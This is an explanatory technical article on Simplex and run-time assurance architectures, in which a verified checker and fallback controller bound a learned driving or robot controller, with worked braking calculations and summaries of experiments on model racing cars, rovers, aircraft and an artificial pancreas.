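# Simplex and Run-Time Assurance Architectures for Learned Driving Functions

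## The doer, the checker and the fallback

In the Simplex architecture for control systems, a complex controller does the normal work and a simple, thoroughly verified controller takes over when the system is about to become unsafe. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, at first for industrial control and radar systems. Aviation engineers use the same idea under the name run-time assurance, which means showing that a system is safe by monitoring and bounding it in operation as well as verifying it beforehand. The design now matters for learned driving functions, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.

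### Why test results are not enough

A learned driving function can drive well for thousands of hours, but it is hard to show that it will not make a rare, catastrophic mistake. In conventional software, a reviewer can read the code that triggers the brakes and compare it with the requirement. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on millions of numerical weights, and engineers generally cannot identify the ones that make the car stop for a pedestrian.

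Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, list several ways in which neural networks misbehave. A network may encounter objects unlike anything in its training data. An attacker may place a printed patch or a specially shaped object in the scene to cause a wrong output with high confidence. Response times also vary, because graphics processors and deep-learning software are designed for good average speed rather than good worst-case speed. Nesti and colleagues treat the network as inherently untrustworthy and design the rest of the system accordingly, leaving aside other researchers' work on proving properties of networks mathematically.

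Test driving is also an impractical way to show that a learned driving function is safe enough. Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, put the safety level that autonomous vehicles need at perhaps one critical failure per billion operating hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a developer would have to log about three billion hours without a critical failure, which would take a thousand cars driving day and night some 340 years. This result depends on the strict target. At one failure per million hours, the same cars would need about four months. But a developer who retrains the network cannot simply count the old version's hours toward the new one.

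In the Simplex design, engineers verify a small component instead of the network. If that component can keep the car within safe limits whatever the network proposes, the network doesn't have to be flawless.

### The three roles

A driving system repeats the same steps many times a second. Perception software turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a world model, which contains the road users with their positions and speeds, the lanes and the free space. A planner then computes a trajectory, a path with a time attached to each point, usually covering the next few seconds. Control software converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Developers may use learned components for any of these steps, and an end-to-end driving network covers all of them at once.

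The doer is the component that normally drives. The checker is a simpler component that compares the car's state, or the trajectory or command that the doer proposes, with a safety envelope, which is a set of limits on speed, distance and position. Nesti and colleagues gave a small rover an envelope because they could not easily write down equations for every unsafe situation it might meet. If the proposal would break the limits, the checker rejects it and the fallback acts, either by running its own controller or by carrying out a stored manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. An intervention occurs whenever the checker replaces or alters the doer's proposal.

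A driving school's dual-control car works in much the same way. The learner is the doer. The instructor, who has a second brake pedal, is both checker and fallback, though engineers often build these as separate components. She watches whether the car is still in the recoverable set, meaning the states from which her pedal can prevent a crash, and brakes just before it leaves. She does not judge whether the learner has chosen the best line through a bend. If she lets a dangerous manoeuvre pass, that is a missed hazard, and if she brakes when the learner's driving was safe, that is a needless intervention. Unlike an instructor, who drives better than her pupil, the fallback in an automated car normally drives worse than the doer, and may be able to stop the car but not finish the trip.

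Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, traces the data through a Simplex system. Sensor readings go to a component that builds the model of the world. Both controllers read the model and each computes a command. A decision component selects one of the two commands, sends it to the actuators, and records it in the model, which uses it to predict the next state. Her example is a remote-controlled car between two walls:

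- The model must locate the car to within 0.25 metres.
- The simple controller must keep the car 0.5 metres from the wall.
- The complex controller may drive only while the car stays 0.75 metres away.

The outer limit here equals the inner limit plus the model's permitted error. That margin would be too small for a moving car. In Crenshaw's example, a car 3 metres from the wall is safe at that instant, but at 3 metres per second it hits the wall one second later.

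Crenshaw also calls the architecture "useless" for tasks that do not divide into a minimal set of features and a desired set. Driving divides fairly well, with avoiding collisions in the minimal set and arriving quickly and comfortably in the desired set.

### From factory upgrades to a general principle

The first Simplex systems were designed to let engineers safely change the software of a running plant, and did not involve machine learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a product's yield on a pilot plant. The line manager kept the change out of the factory because the technician who had written the control code had left the company, and the last attempt to modify the code had halted the whole process.

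The standard protection at the time, running the same program on several computers that voted on the output, made matters worse. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the others outvoted them and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded the majority and the new program had a bug, the system failed. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox. They resolved it by no longer requiring identical outputs. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both keep the physical system within the same requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. A trusted safety unit handles communication between the new controller and the rest of the system, and can lock the controller out.

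To demonstrate this, Sha and colleagues had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, even if their changes contained bugs. They reported that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a vapour-deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

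In 2001 Sha turned the technique into a general argument, in an article called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Foo, in slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, sets out the reasoning. Sha starts from three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, bugs are not all equal (so that further effort brings diminishing returns), and budgets are finite. A simple formula satisfies all three. The probability that a program runs for a time t without failure is

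R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's logical complexity, measured by the number of cases that someone would have to check, E is the development effort, and k is a constant.

The formula can be used to compare ways of spending the same budget. With a budget of E = 10, in units where kCt equals 1, one program that absorbs all of it has a reliability of about 0.90. Three teams with a third of the budget each produce programs of reliability 0.74, and a majority vote among the three reaches only 0.83. Voting is more reliable than the single program only at budgets above roughly 22, and only if the three teams make independent mistakes, which no known method can ensure. If the system instead uses a test that recognises a wrong answer, so that it can try the next program, the same three programs reach 0.98. That figure assumes a perfect test, which Sha concedes is hard to obtain. He concludes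 that reliability comes from a simple and reliable core that secures the critical functions, not from diversity as such.

Sha illustrates this with sorting a list, an example he describes in detail in a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers can verify BubbleSort, a slow and simple program, but not a complicated fast one. They let the fast program work on the list through a verified intermediary that lets it reorder items but not add, delete or change them. When it finishes, a verified routine runs once through the list to check that the items are in order. A timer stops the fast program if it takes too long. If the check fails or the time runs out, BubbleSort sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that the proof would hold even if a human did the sorting. His paper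 opens with a safety-critical system in which a human is the doer, a hospital patient who controls the dose from a painkiller pump.

A steering command can't be checked the way a sorted list can, because there is no general way to tell whether two degrees of left steering is correct. A computer can also discard a badly sorted list and start again from the original, while a car that has left its lane cannot return to the moment before. Sha's checker therefore works out the state a command would lead to and judges that instead of the command itself. It always rejects a command that might lead to instability and gives any other command "the benefit of doubt". Many poor commands pass this test, such as a clumsy lane change that leaves the car in a recoverable state.

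Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

The argument depends on three conditions that the engineers must verify. Faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the checker or the fallback, the fallback must run on time, and it must work under every fault that the engineers have assumed possible. A design that lets the doer override the checker with an "all clear" breaks the first condition, even if there are good reasons for the override. Nesti and colleagues meet the conditions on a single chip by running the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated virtual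 machines. The safety side controls the sensors and actuators, so the network cannot drive the motors directly.

### One design, several vocabularies

The same design has different names in different fields. The aviation terms below come from ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance in aircraft.

| Role | Control theory | Aviation | Car industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doer | advanced, complex or high-performance controller | complex function | doer, nominal channel |
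| Checker | decision module, decision logic | safety monitor | checker, safety supervisor |
| Fallback | baseline, safety or high-assurance controller | recovery function | fallback, safety channel |
| Whole design | Simplex architecture | run-time assurance | doer/checker pair, monitor/actuator pair |

The terms match only loosely. In the car industry, "checker" or "safety supervisor" sometimes includes the fallback, so a reader has to look at what each box in a diagram does.

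The doer/checker wording goes back to Koopman and Wagner's work at Carnegie Mellon. Their *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016) still used the term monitor/actuator pair, in which the "actuator" was machine-learning software that usually works but might sometimes be unsafe. The word was awkward because engineers already use it for brakes and steering motors, and by early 2019 Koopman was writing of a Doer and a Checker. Koopman, Wagner and two colleagues also obtained a patent, *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). The term then spread, and The Autonomous (2021), an industry initiative on the safety of automated driving, planned a working group that might specify the checks a "Checker" performs, including those for collisions, instability, lane departure and speeding.

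### Faults and insufficiencies

A doer can go wrong through a fault or an insufficiency. A fault is a departure from the design, such as a broken camera cable, a flipped memory bit, or a programming error that makes the code violate its specification. An insufficiency is a case in which every part works as built but the result is still wrong. A network trained on few examples of overturned lorries, for instance, may classify one as open road even though the camera and processor are working and the weights are the same ones that passed the tests. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers insufficiencies.

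The usual remedies for faults do little against insufficiencies. A second copy of the same network, given the same image, makes the same mistake. Sha and colleagues objected in 1995 that replication offers no defence against design errors. Self-tests and heartbeat signals (regular pulses that show a computer is still running) reveal some computer crashes, but they can't detect that a fault-free network has proposed a path into a lorry. A checker that compares the proposed path with the envelope can catch both kinds of error, because the comparison does not depend on the cause. This is the main reason why a design developed for buggy factory software suits learned driving functions.

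*Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which Sha co-wrote, applies the concern to self-driving software. It describes the open-source versions of this software as complex, interdependent tasks that rely heavily on machine learning. The checker for such software can have insufficiencies of its own. Verification shows that a checker meets its specification, but not that the specification covers everything that happens on a road. For example, a correctly coded rule about the distance to the vehicle ahead does not address a cyclist approaching from the side.

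A single cause can also defeat both the doer and the checker. This is a common-cause failure. In the early demonstrations, the pendulum stayed upright whatever bug the audience put into the control software, but Crenshaw observes that it would have fallen if a sensor had been faulty or corrupt.

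## How the checker decides when to take over

Even when the sensors work and the checker knows the car's position and speed, it must decide many times a second whether to leave the doer in control. If it takes over too early, the fallback ends up doing most of the driving, and if it takes over too late, the fallback cannot prevent the crash. A safe rule is easy to write, because a checker could always choose the fallback. *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes the difficulty as avoiding more caution than safety requires.

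### Why "switch when unsafe" is too late

The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety limit at this moment. For a car approaching a stopped lorry, that means every combination of distance and speed in which the two are not touching. The recoverable set is smaller. A car one metre from the lorry at 15 m/s is in the safe set but outside the recoverable set, because no brake can stop it in a metre.

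A checker that waits for the car to leave the safe set acts at the moment of collision. Waiting for the car to leave the recoverable set is also too late, because outside that set, by definition, the fallback can't guarantee a rescue. The checker therefore has to act while the car is still recoverable. At each check, it works out every state the car could reach before the next check with the doer in control. It lets the doer's command through only if all of those states are recoverable; otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

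*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) outlines the short proof that this works. Suppose the car starts in a recoverable state. If the checker accepts the doer's command, the car will still be recoverable at the next check. If it rejects the command, the fallback starts from a recoverable state and keeps the car safe. The same reasoning applies at every later check, regardless of how the doer chose its command.

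Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, apply the rule to a delivery robot on a pavement two metres wide. They begin with the fallback's region of attraction, the states from which the fallback will steer the robot back to its path. They then remove the states that break a safety limit, here any position more than a metre from the path. The remaining set must also be invariant, meaning that the fallback never takes the robot out of it. Otherwise, a robot could start half a metre from the path and swing more than a metre away before returning to it.

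### A braking example

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 6 m/s². The textbook braking distance is v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the deceleration, which gives 225/12 = 18.75 m. A naive checker would let the doer drive until the gap shrank to that distance.

The textbook formula assumes that the brakes act at once. In this car, the checker runs every 0.1 s and the brakes take 0.3 s to respond. Until they do, the car may still be accelerating at 2 m/s². If the checker accepts the doer's command now and rejects the next one, the brakes begin to act 0.4 s from now. The worst case is then:

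1. The car reaches 15 + 2 × 0.4 = 15.8 m/s before the brakes act.
2. It covers 15 × 0.4 + ½ × 2 × 0.4² = 6.16 m in that time.
3. It needs a further 15.8²/(2 × 6) = 20.80 m to stop.
4. The total is 26.96 m, or about 27.0 m.

The checker may therefore accept the command only if the gap is at least 27.0 m. If it accepts the command at 18.75 m, the car travels 6.16 m before the brakes act, which leaves 12.59 m to stop. The car then hits the obstacle at √(15.8² − 2 × 6 × 12.59) ≈ 9.9 m/s, or about 36 km/h.

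The edge of the recoverable set lies between these two distances. If the checker rejects the doer immediately, the only delay is the 0.3 s brake delay, and the car needs 24.9 m. At a gap of 26 m the car is still recoverable, but another 0.1 s under the doer could change that, so the checker must take over. A moving obstacle would require further assumptions about its behavior.

### Computing the recoverable set in advance

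The braking example has only two state variables, distance and speed, and a formula gives the edge of the recoverable set. Steering adds the car's sideways position and heading, and more detailed models add further variables. With these extra variables, there is usually no simple formula for the edge, so engineers compute an approximation before the system goes into service.

One method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that keeps falling while the fallback is in control. The states whose number is below a chosen value form a level set. Because the number only falls, a system that starts inside the level set stays there. If the level set contains no unsafe state, every state in it is recoverable.

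For a linear system, engineers can use the function xᵀPx, where x is the list of state variables and P is a matrix. The states where xᵀPx < 1 then form an ellipsoid. Bak and colleagues describe a standard optimisation problem, called a linear matrix inequality, that yields both P and the settings of a matching fallback controller.

This method rejects many recoverable states. The ellipsoid includes only states in which the fallback never needs the full force of its motor or brakes, although using full force could often still save the system. An ellipsoid also fits a region with corners badly, and the fit gets worse as variables are added. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only about 0.25% of its box. Engineers must also leave a buffer inside the ellipsoid because they do not know which command the doer will send. Yang, Islam and colleagues instead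 identify the recoverable region with barrier certificates, a related kind of proof.

Backward reachability starts from the crash states and works back in time to find the backward reachable tube. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines this tube as the states from which the worst disturbance forces a failure within a given time, whatever the controller does. From any state outside the tube, some sequence of commands avoids a crash for that length of time.

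A checker cannot treat every state outside the tube as recoverable, because the computation assumes the best possible controller. If a car could still swerve around an obstacle but its fallback can only brake, the state may lie outside the tube even though the fallback cannot recover from it. Engineers can either use the best controller from the computation as the fallback or repeat the computation with their actual fallback.

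The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The usual method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, lays a grid over all possible states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial on the method, concludes that using it directly is intractable in most cases.

Bak and colleagues estimate the computing time for a related approach, in which engineers simulate the fallback from every point on a grid of states. With 100 values for each of 11 state variables, the grid has 10²² points, and simulating them at one microsecond each would take 317 million years. An hour of computing allows only about seven values per variable, which for an angle means steps of roughly 51 degrees. Even then, the simulations cannot establish with certainty what happens from a state between two grid points.

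*Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) splits a system into smaller subsystems, which makes the computation orders of magnitude faster. The results can be slightly too cautious when the disturbances are adversarial, and the method works only for systems whose equations can be split this way. The classical method is still limited to systems with few variables because it uses a grid, according to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026).

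### Computing reachable states on board

At each check, the checker described by Bak and colleagues computes only whether the system could still recover if the doer's present command ran for one more interval from the present state. This takes much less computation than finding every recoverable state.

Some checkers use a precomputed ellipsoid as a target and let the doer leave it. At each check, the on-board computer predicts what would happen if the doer's command ran for one interval and the fallback then took over. The checker accepts the command if the fallback would bring the system back into the ellipsoid without breaking a limit on the way. The prediction can stop once the system enters the ellipsoid, because the Lyapunov proof covers what happens inside it.

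The prediction has to cover every state that the system might be in, so the algorithm tracks a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each variable. It works in steps:

1. The engineers supply a function that bounds how fast each variable can change anywhere inside a given box.
2. From those bounds, the algorithm works out how far each face of the box could move in a short time.
3. It moves the faces accordingly and repeats the calculation from the new box.
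4. When it reaches the end of the prediction, it starts again with steps half as long, and continues until its time runs out.

Each face of a box moves at least as far as the system could, so no real trajectory can escape the boxes if the bounds are right. The boxes are therefore too large, so the checker may reject a safe command, but it will not accept a dangerous one. This excess size grows with every step, so the method suits short predictions. Halving the step length makes the boxes tighter.

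Bak and colleagues tested the method on a model of an inverted pendulum with four state variables and a limited motor. They reported a 227% expansion of the doer's region and estimated by simulation that the best possible expansion was 247%. The journal article *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016) reports that the region was over twice as large as with the earlier approach, and that the computation ran in real time on ARM processors and small Atmel microcontrollers. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) also extend the recoverable region during operation, by verifying states that the system encounters. One of their test cases is driving on a race track.

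### A test on model racing cars

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tried the approach on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, a camera and a small Nvidia computer. They tested three doers:

- Pure pursuit follows a fixed line along the centre of the track and ignores obstacles.
- The disparity extender steers towards the widest gap, and had won an F1/10 competition in 2019.
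- The vision network, which uses an architecture called DAVE-2, turns camera images into steering commands. Musau and colleagues trained it to imitate a path-following controller on a track without obstacles.

The fallback was a cautious version of the disparity extender. It drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped if an obstacle came within half a metre.

Musau and colleagues' checker ran 20 times a second. Each time, it computed the boxes that the car could occupy over the next second if the doer's command stayed fixed, and checked whether they overlapped obstacles, walls or the predicted positions of other cars. This differs from the switching rule because the checker did not compute whether the fallback could recover. Musau and colleagues chose one second because the car could stop in about that time at speeds below 1.5 m/s. They acknowledge that the car could still enter a state from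 which every trajectory ends in a collision.

They ran each doer in simulation at three speeds, with two sizes of field, and with and without obstacles. Each of these 12 configurations had five runs of one minute. Converted from percentages into runs, their collision results are:

| Doer | Runs with a collision, no switch | Runs with a collision, with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
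| Vision network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Disparity extender | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The switch eliminated collisions for pure pursuit and cut them by about 70% for the vision network. Musau and colleagues' figures show an overall increase for the disparity extender, although they describe a meaningful decrease. The disparity extender crashed in four configurations without the switch and in none of those four with it. In two others, at 0.5 m/s in the smaller field, it never crashed without the switch but crashed in every run with it. The checker passed only about 17% of its commands in those two configurations, so the slow fallback did most of the driving.

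The vision network did worst at 1.5 m/s in the smaller field with obstacles, where four runs in five still ended in a collision. For both doers, all the remaining collisions happened in the smaller field, which the switching rule does not predict. In later experiments, Musau and colleagues eliminated all collisions by making the checker look further ahead, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

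### What the proof needs from the implementation

The proof assumes the checker always finishes on time. In the braking example, if the checker accepts the doer's command at exactly 26.96 m and then misses its next check, the brakes act 0.1 s later than planned and the car hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

Musau and colleagues gave their computation 25 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control period. On the car's computer, it took about 10 milliseconds on average and exceeded this limit in at most 0.03% of checks. On a laptop that ran the simulations, it exceeded the limit in nearly 3%. They used ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a task will run, and reported the longest times they observed rather than a proven maximum.

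A proof needs the maximum running time. Bak and colleagues show that their algorithm takes a limited number of steps, but it is designed to keep refining its answer until time runs out. In *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, Lübke and Schupp (2021) note that many safety-critical systems require a known upper bound on each task's running time. They fix the precision of the computation in advance according to the time left before the deadline. Their smallest proven bound is 32.861 milliseconds, on an Infineon microprocessor. That would fit within the 100 milliseconds between checks in the braking example, though the time for a real car would depend on its model and processor.

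The vehicle model must also be right. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6. A checker that still uses the 27.0 m threshold lets the car hit the obstacle at about 9.1 m/s, although the code is correct and runs on time. Planning for 4 m/s² raises the threshold to 37.4 m, which on a dry road means taking over about 10 m earlier than necessary.

Models do not transfer well from one vehicle to another. When Musau and colleagues fitted the same equations to the simulated and physical F1/10 cars, the physical car's motor constant was about a ninth of the simulated car's. The equations work well only below about 5 m/s.

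Engineers can allow for errors by giving the checker a range of values instead of one, but the boxes then grow and the fallback drives more. Musau and colleagues measured this in simulation with the vision network. The network was in control about 80% of the time with exact parameters and a known position, and 45% of the time with 30% uncertainty in the parameters. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, as a real car must, the network was in control under 2% of the time at 45% uncertainty.

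The proof also assumes that the checker and fallback keep running when the doer's computer fails. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the doer's control software. If the doer crashes the operating system that all three components share, the checker stops too. Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor to separate the doer's software from that of the checker and fallback, but all three still depend on one chip.

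*The System-Level Simplex Architecture* (2009) extends Simplex protection to faults in the operating system and microprocessor by putting part of the design into dedicated hardware. The design process automatically builds and checks a description of the system, then generates the code that defines the circuit. In tests on an inverted pendulum, the design withstood deliberate faults in both the control software and the operating system. The paper also applies the design to a cardiac pacemaker and compares its safety guarantees with those of an earlier generation of pacemaker.

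### Can the doer be anything?

Musau and colleagues say the nature of the doer doesn't matter, because their checker evaluates only the effects of the doer's commands. The switching rule supports this in principle, and engineers can replace the doer without redoing the proof.

The doer's influence on the car must still have known limits. The 27.0 m in the braking example depends on the car accelerating at no more than 2 m/s² before the brakes act. If the doer could command 4 m/s² between checks, the car would need 29.3 m to stop, and a checker using the old threshold would let the car hit the obstacle at about 5.3 m/s. A component that the doer cannot bypass has to enforce the limit, and engineers must verify that component along with the checker.

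The checker's information about the world must also be sound. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks. They warn that errors and uncertainty in perception carry over into the world model that such a layer relies on. If the doer and the checker use the same learned perception, that perception needs scrutiny as well as the doer.

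In the racing experiment, the two doers, pure pursuit and the vision network, had the same checker and fallback. With the switch in place, pure pursuit never crashed, but the network crashed in a fifth of its runs. At 1.5 m/s, the checker passed only between 19% and 38% of the network's commands. No one had verified the fallback or shown that it could recover from every state in which it took over, so the doer's mistakes still affected the outcome.

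## The fallback controller and the return of control

The fallback in the racing experiment drove slowly and stopped for obstacles, yet the car still crashed after the fallback took over. Caution is not enough for a fallback, which must keep the system safe from every state in which the checker can call on it, for as long as necessary. That may be until the doer can drive again or until someone collects the car.

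*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies both conditions to the recoverable set, which must contain no unsafe states and, like the delivery robot's, must be invariant. Its first example is a small rover whose fallback starts by braking. The rover is recoverable if its nearest obstacle is farther away than the braking distance, plus a safety margin of 0.2 m, plus 0.01 m for anything that might stick out between two sensor beams. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, with braking at 1.6 m/s², the total is 0.41 m.

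Another example is an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback switches the insulin pump off, but the pump cannot take back insulin it has already delivered, so blood glucose may keep falling. The checker must therefore reject a dose early enough that switching off the pump would still keep glucose above the lower limit of 4 mmol/L.

### Where a car can stop

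The obvious fallback for a car is to brake to a standstill. Engineers can verify this maneuver with a short formula, and a stationary car doesn't run into anything. In an empty lane, the car can stay stopped indefinitely.

When the fallback controller stops a car in a motorway lane, the car's safety depends on the drivers behind. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reviewed reaction-time research for a report that Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, filed with California's utilities regulator. It found that drivers at night take roughly 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard. At 108 km/h, a driver covers 60 to 90 m in that time and another 75 m braking at 6 m/s². A car that has stopped just past a bend, where drivers behind can see it from only 100 m away, is therefore in danger even if its own brakes worked well.

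Stopping on a railway crossing fails the second condition because a train will eventually come. The fallback must therefore keep driving until the car is clear, and the checker must keep the doer from entering the crossing unless there is room on the far side.

The industry calls a fallback's target state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term is too strong, because SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal. Cruise's cars stopped in different places depending on how much driving ability remained. After a serious malfunction, the car pulled over. If it had lost part of its main driving function, it slowed gradually and avoided places such as intersections. If it had lost all of it, it stopped quickly in its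 lane.

### A backup plan that is always ready

Pulling over takes steering, a view of the road and a choice of place, so a fallback that can do it is much harder to verify than one that only brakes. The Black-Box Simplex Architecture removes the need for that proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, let the fallback be unverified and even wrong, and have the checker examine each plan it produces. Every time step runs as follows:

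1. The doer proposes one command.
2. The fallback extends it into a sequence, which starts with the doer's command and should end in a safe state.
3. The checker predicts where the sequence leads. If the sequence is permanently safe, meaning that no limit is broken along the way or afterwards while its last command repeats for ever, the checker stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise the old one stays.
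4. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence and removes it from the list.

Suppose a car has stored the plan "hold this speed for one step, then brake to a standstill". After the first step, the doer proposes accelerating towards a stopped lorry, and the fallback can find no way to stop in time after that. The checker rejects the new sequence, so the car brakes, following the stored plan that the checker has already tested to its end.

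The stored sequence is always permanently safe, because the system starts with a permanently safe sequence and the checker replaces it only with another one. This proof doesn't depend on the quality of the doer or the fallback. A slow checker is also less dangerous than in the original design, where a missed check could mean a collision. If a check doesn't finish in time, the computer abandons it and follows the stored sequence.

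This proof would also hold for a checker that rejected everything, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result, which they call transparency. The doer keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the fallback finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe sequence.

This requires a bigger checker. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues concede in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, a two-page version, that verifying sequences quickly enough "is not an easy problem". The stored commands are fixed in advance and cannot correct for a gust of wind or a slippery patch, so the checker has to allow for every position that such disturbances could produce.

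In one of the simulated case studies, robots started evenly spaced on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers solved an optimisation problem at each step, and Mehmood and colleagues made them unreliable by stopping the solver early. With seven robots, the fallback at one point produced paths that crossed. The checker rejected them, and the stored plan brought the robots safely apart. With twelve robots, the checker switched to stored commands ten times. All twelve still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

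The other study used a detailed model of F-16 aircraft that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that other researchers had compressed from the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu has covered two aircraft at a time, but Mehmood and colleagues applied it to more. They required the aircraft to stay 1,500 feet apart, whereas a near mid-air collision is usually defined as a separation of less than 500 feet.

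| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe with or without the checker, but on their own they pushed the aircraft far off their routes, while the checker let the aircraft pass near the limit. These results are little evidence about a real F-16, because Mehmood and colleagues checked the aircraft by simulation, which gives a guarantee only for a system that behaves as the model does.

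For seven robots, a check that allowed for sensor noise took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, and one that allowed for disturbances took about 2 milliseconds, within a 300-millisecond time step. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for the whole group in the two seconds between decisions, and crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A system on that scale would need faster code or many processors.

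### Handing control back

In the original Simplex systems, a doer that had proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until a person turned it back on. That works in a factory with an operator at hand, but a robotaxi that needed a technician after every intervention would be of little use.

Automatic return causes a problem if the same threshold governs takeover and return. For example, when the rover is 0.41 m from a wall, the fallback brakes, and one step later the rover is slower and counts as recoverable again. The doer resumes and accelerates, and the fallback takes over again at the next check. The rover jerks between braking and accelerating at the boundary, with neither controller in charge long enough to achieve anything.

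Hysteresis, a gap between the thresholds for takeover and return, prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth. Thermostats use the same method. A heater that comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21 doesn't repeatedly switch on and off around 20. Phan and colleagues build hysteresis into a reverse-switching condition, which must hold before the doer gets control back. For the rover, the nearest obstacle must be at least 0.81 m away, about twice the takeover distance at top speed. From there, the doer cannot trigger another takeover for at least four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

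The pancreas example uses a different condition. The computer simulates the doer for the next ten time units and returns control only if the doer would not trigger a takeover in that time. The doer can therefore regain control close to the boundary if it is about to move away from it, but the condition relies on predicting what a neural network will do. A wrong prediction makes control less smooth but does not compromise safety, since the checker can take over again at any step.

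Hysteresis also requires the fallback to do more than brake. A rover that only braked could stop 0.3 m from a wall and stay there, because the doer needs 0.81 m to regain control. Phan and colleagues' fallback therefore stops, picks a safe direction at random, turns, and drives until the return condition holds. Black-Box Simplex has no hysteresis. Its checker accepts the doer's next command as soon as a safe sequence of commands can follow it, which keeps the doer in control for longer but does not prevent rapid switching.

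### Retraining the doer on its rejected actions

Returning control makes little sense if the doer repeats its mistake. In the Neural Simplex Architecture, the doer is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing actions. The system does not carry them out, but it computes where each would have led and penalises the network heavily for every rejected action. In the rover study, the penalty was 20,000 points and the reward for reaching the target was 10,000.

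Phan and colleagues do not train the network on the fallback's actions, though this would be simpler, because the network would come to drive like the fallback. On a simulated pendulum, they also tested a related scheme in which the network learned from the fallback's action whenever its own was rejected. The trained network proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. When training instead penalised the rejected action itself, the trained network proposed none. This is probably because the first network's rejected actions never appeared in its training data, so it did not learn to avoid them.

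The rover had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. Over 10,000 runs from random starting points, the fallback took over in 456, and the network went through about 71,000 updates while it waited. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone, without checker or fallback, on 1,000 starting points:

| Outcome | Before retraining | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
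| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates, which concentrated on the places where the rover got into trouble, helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training. After the first 20,000 updates, though, the average score was slightly worse than at the start. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the results show only that the rover learned one course well.

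For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues deliberately left the network under-trained. The fallback took over 250 times in the first 400 simulated runs and never in the remaining 9,600. On its own, the network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

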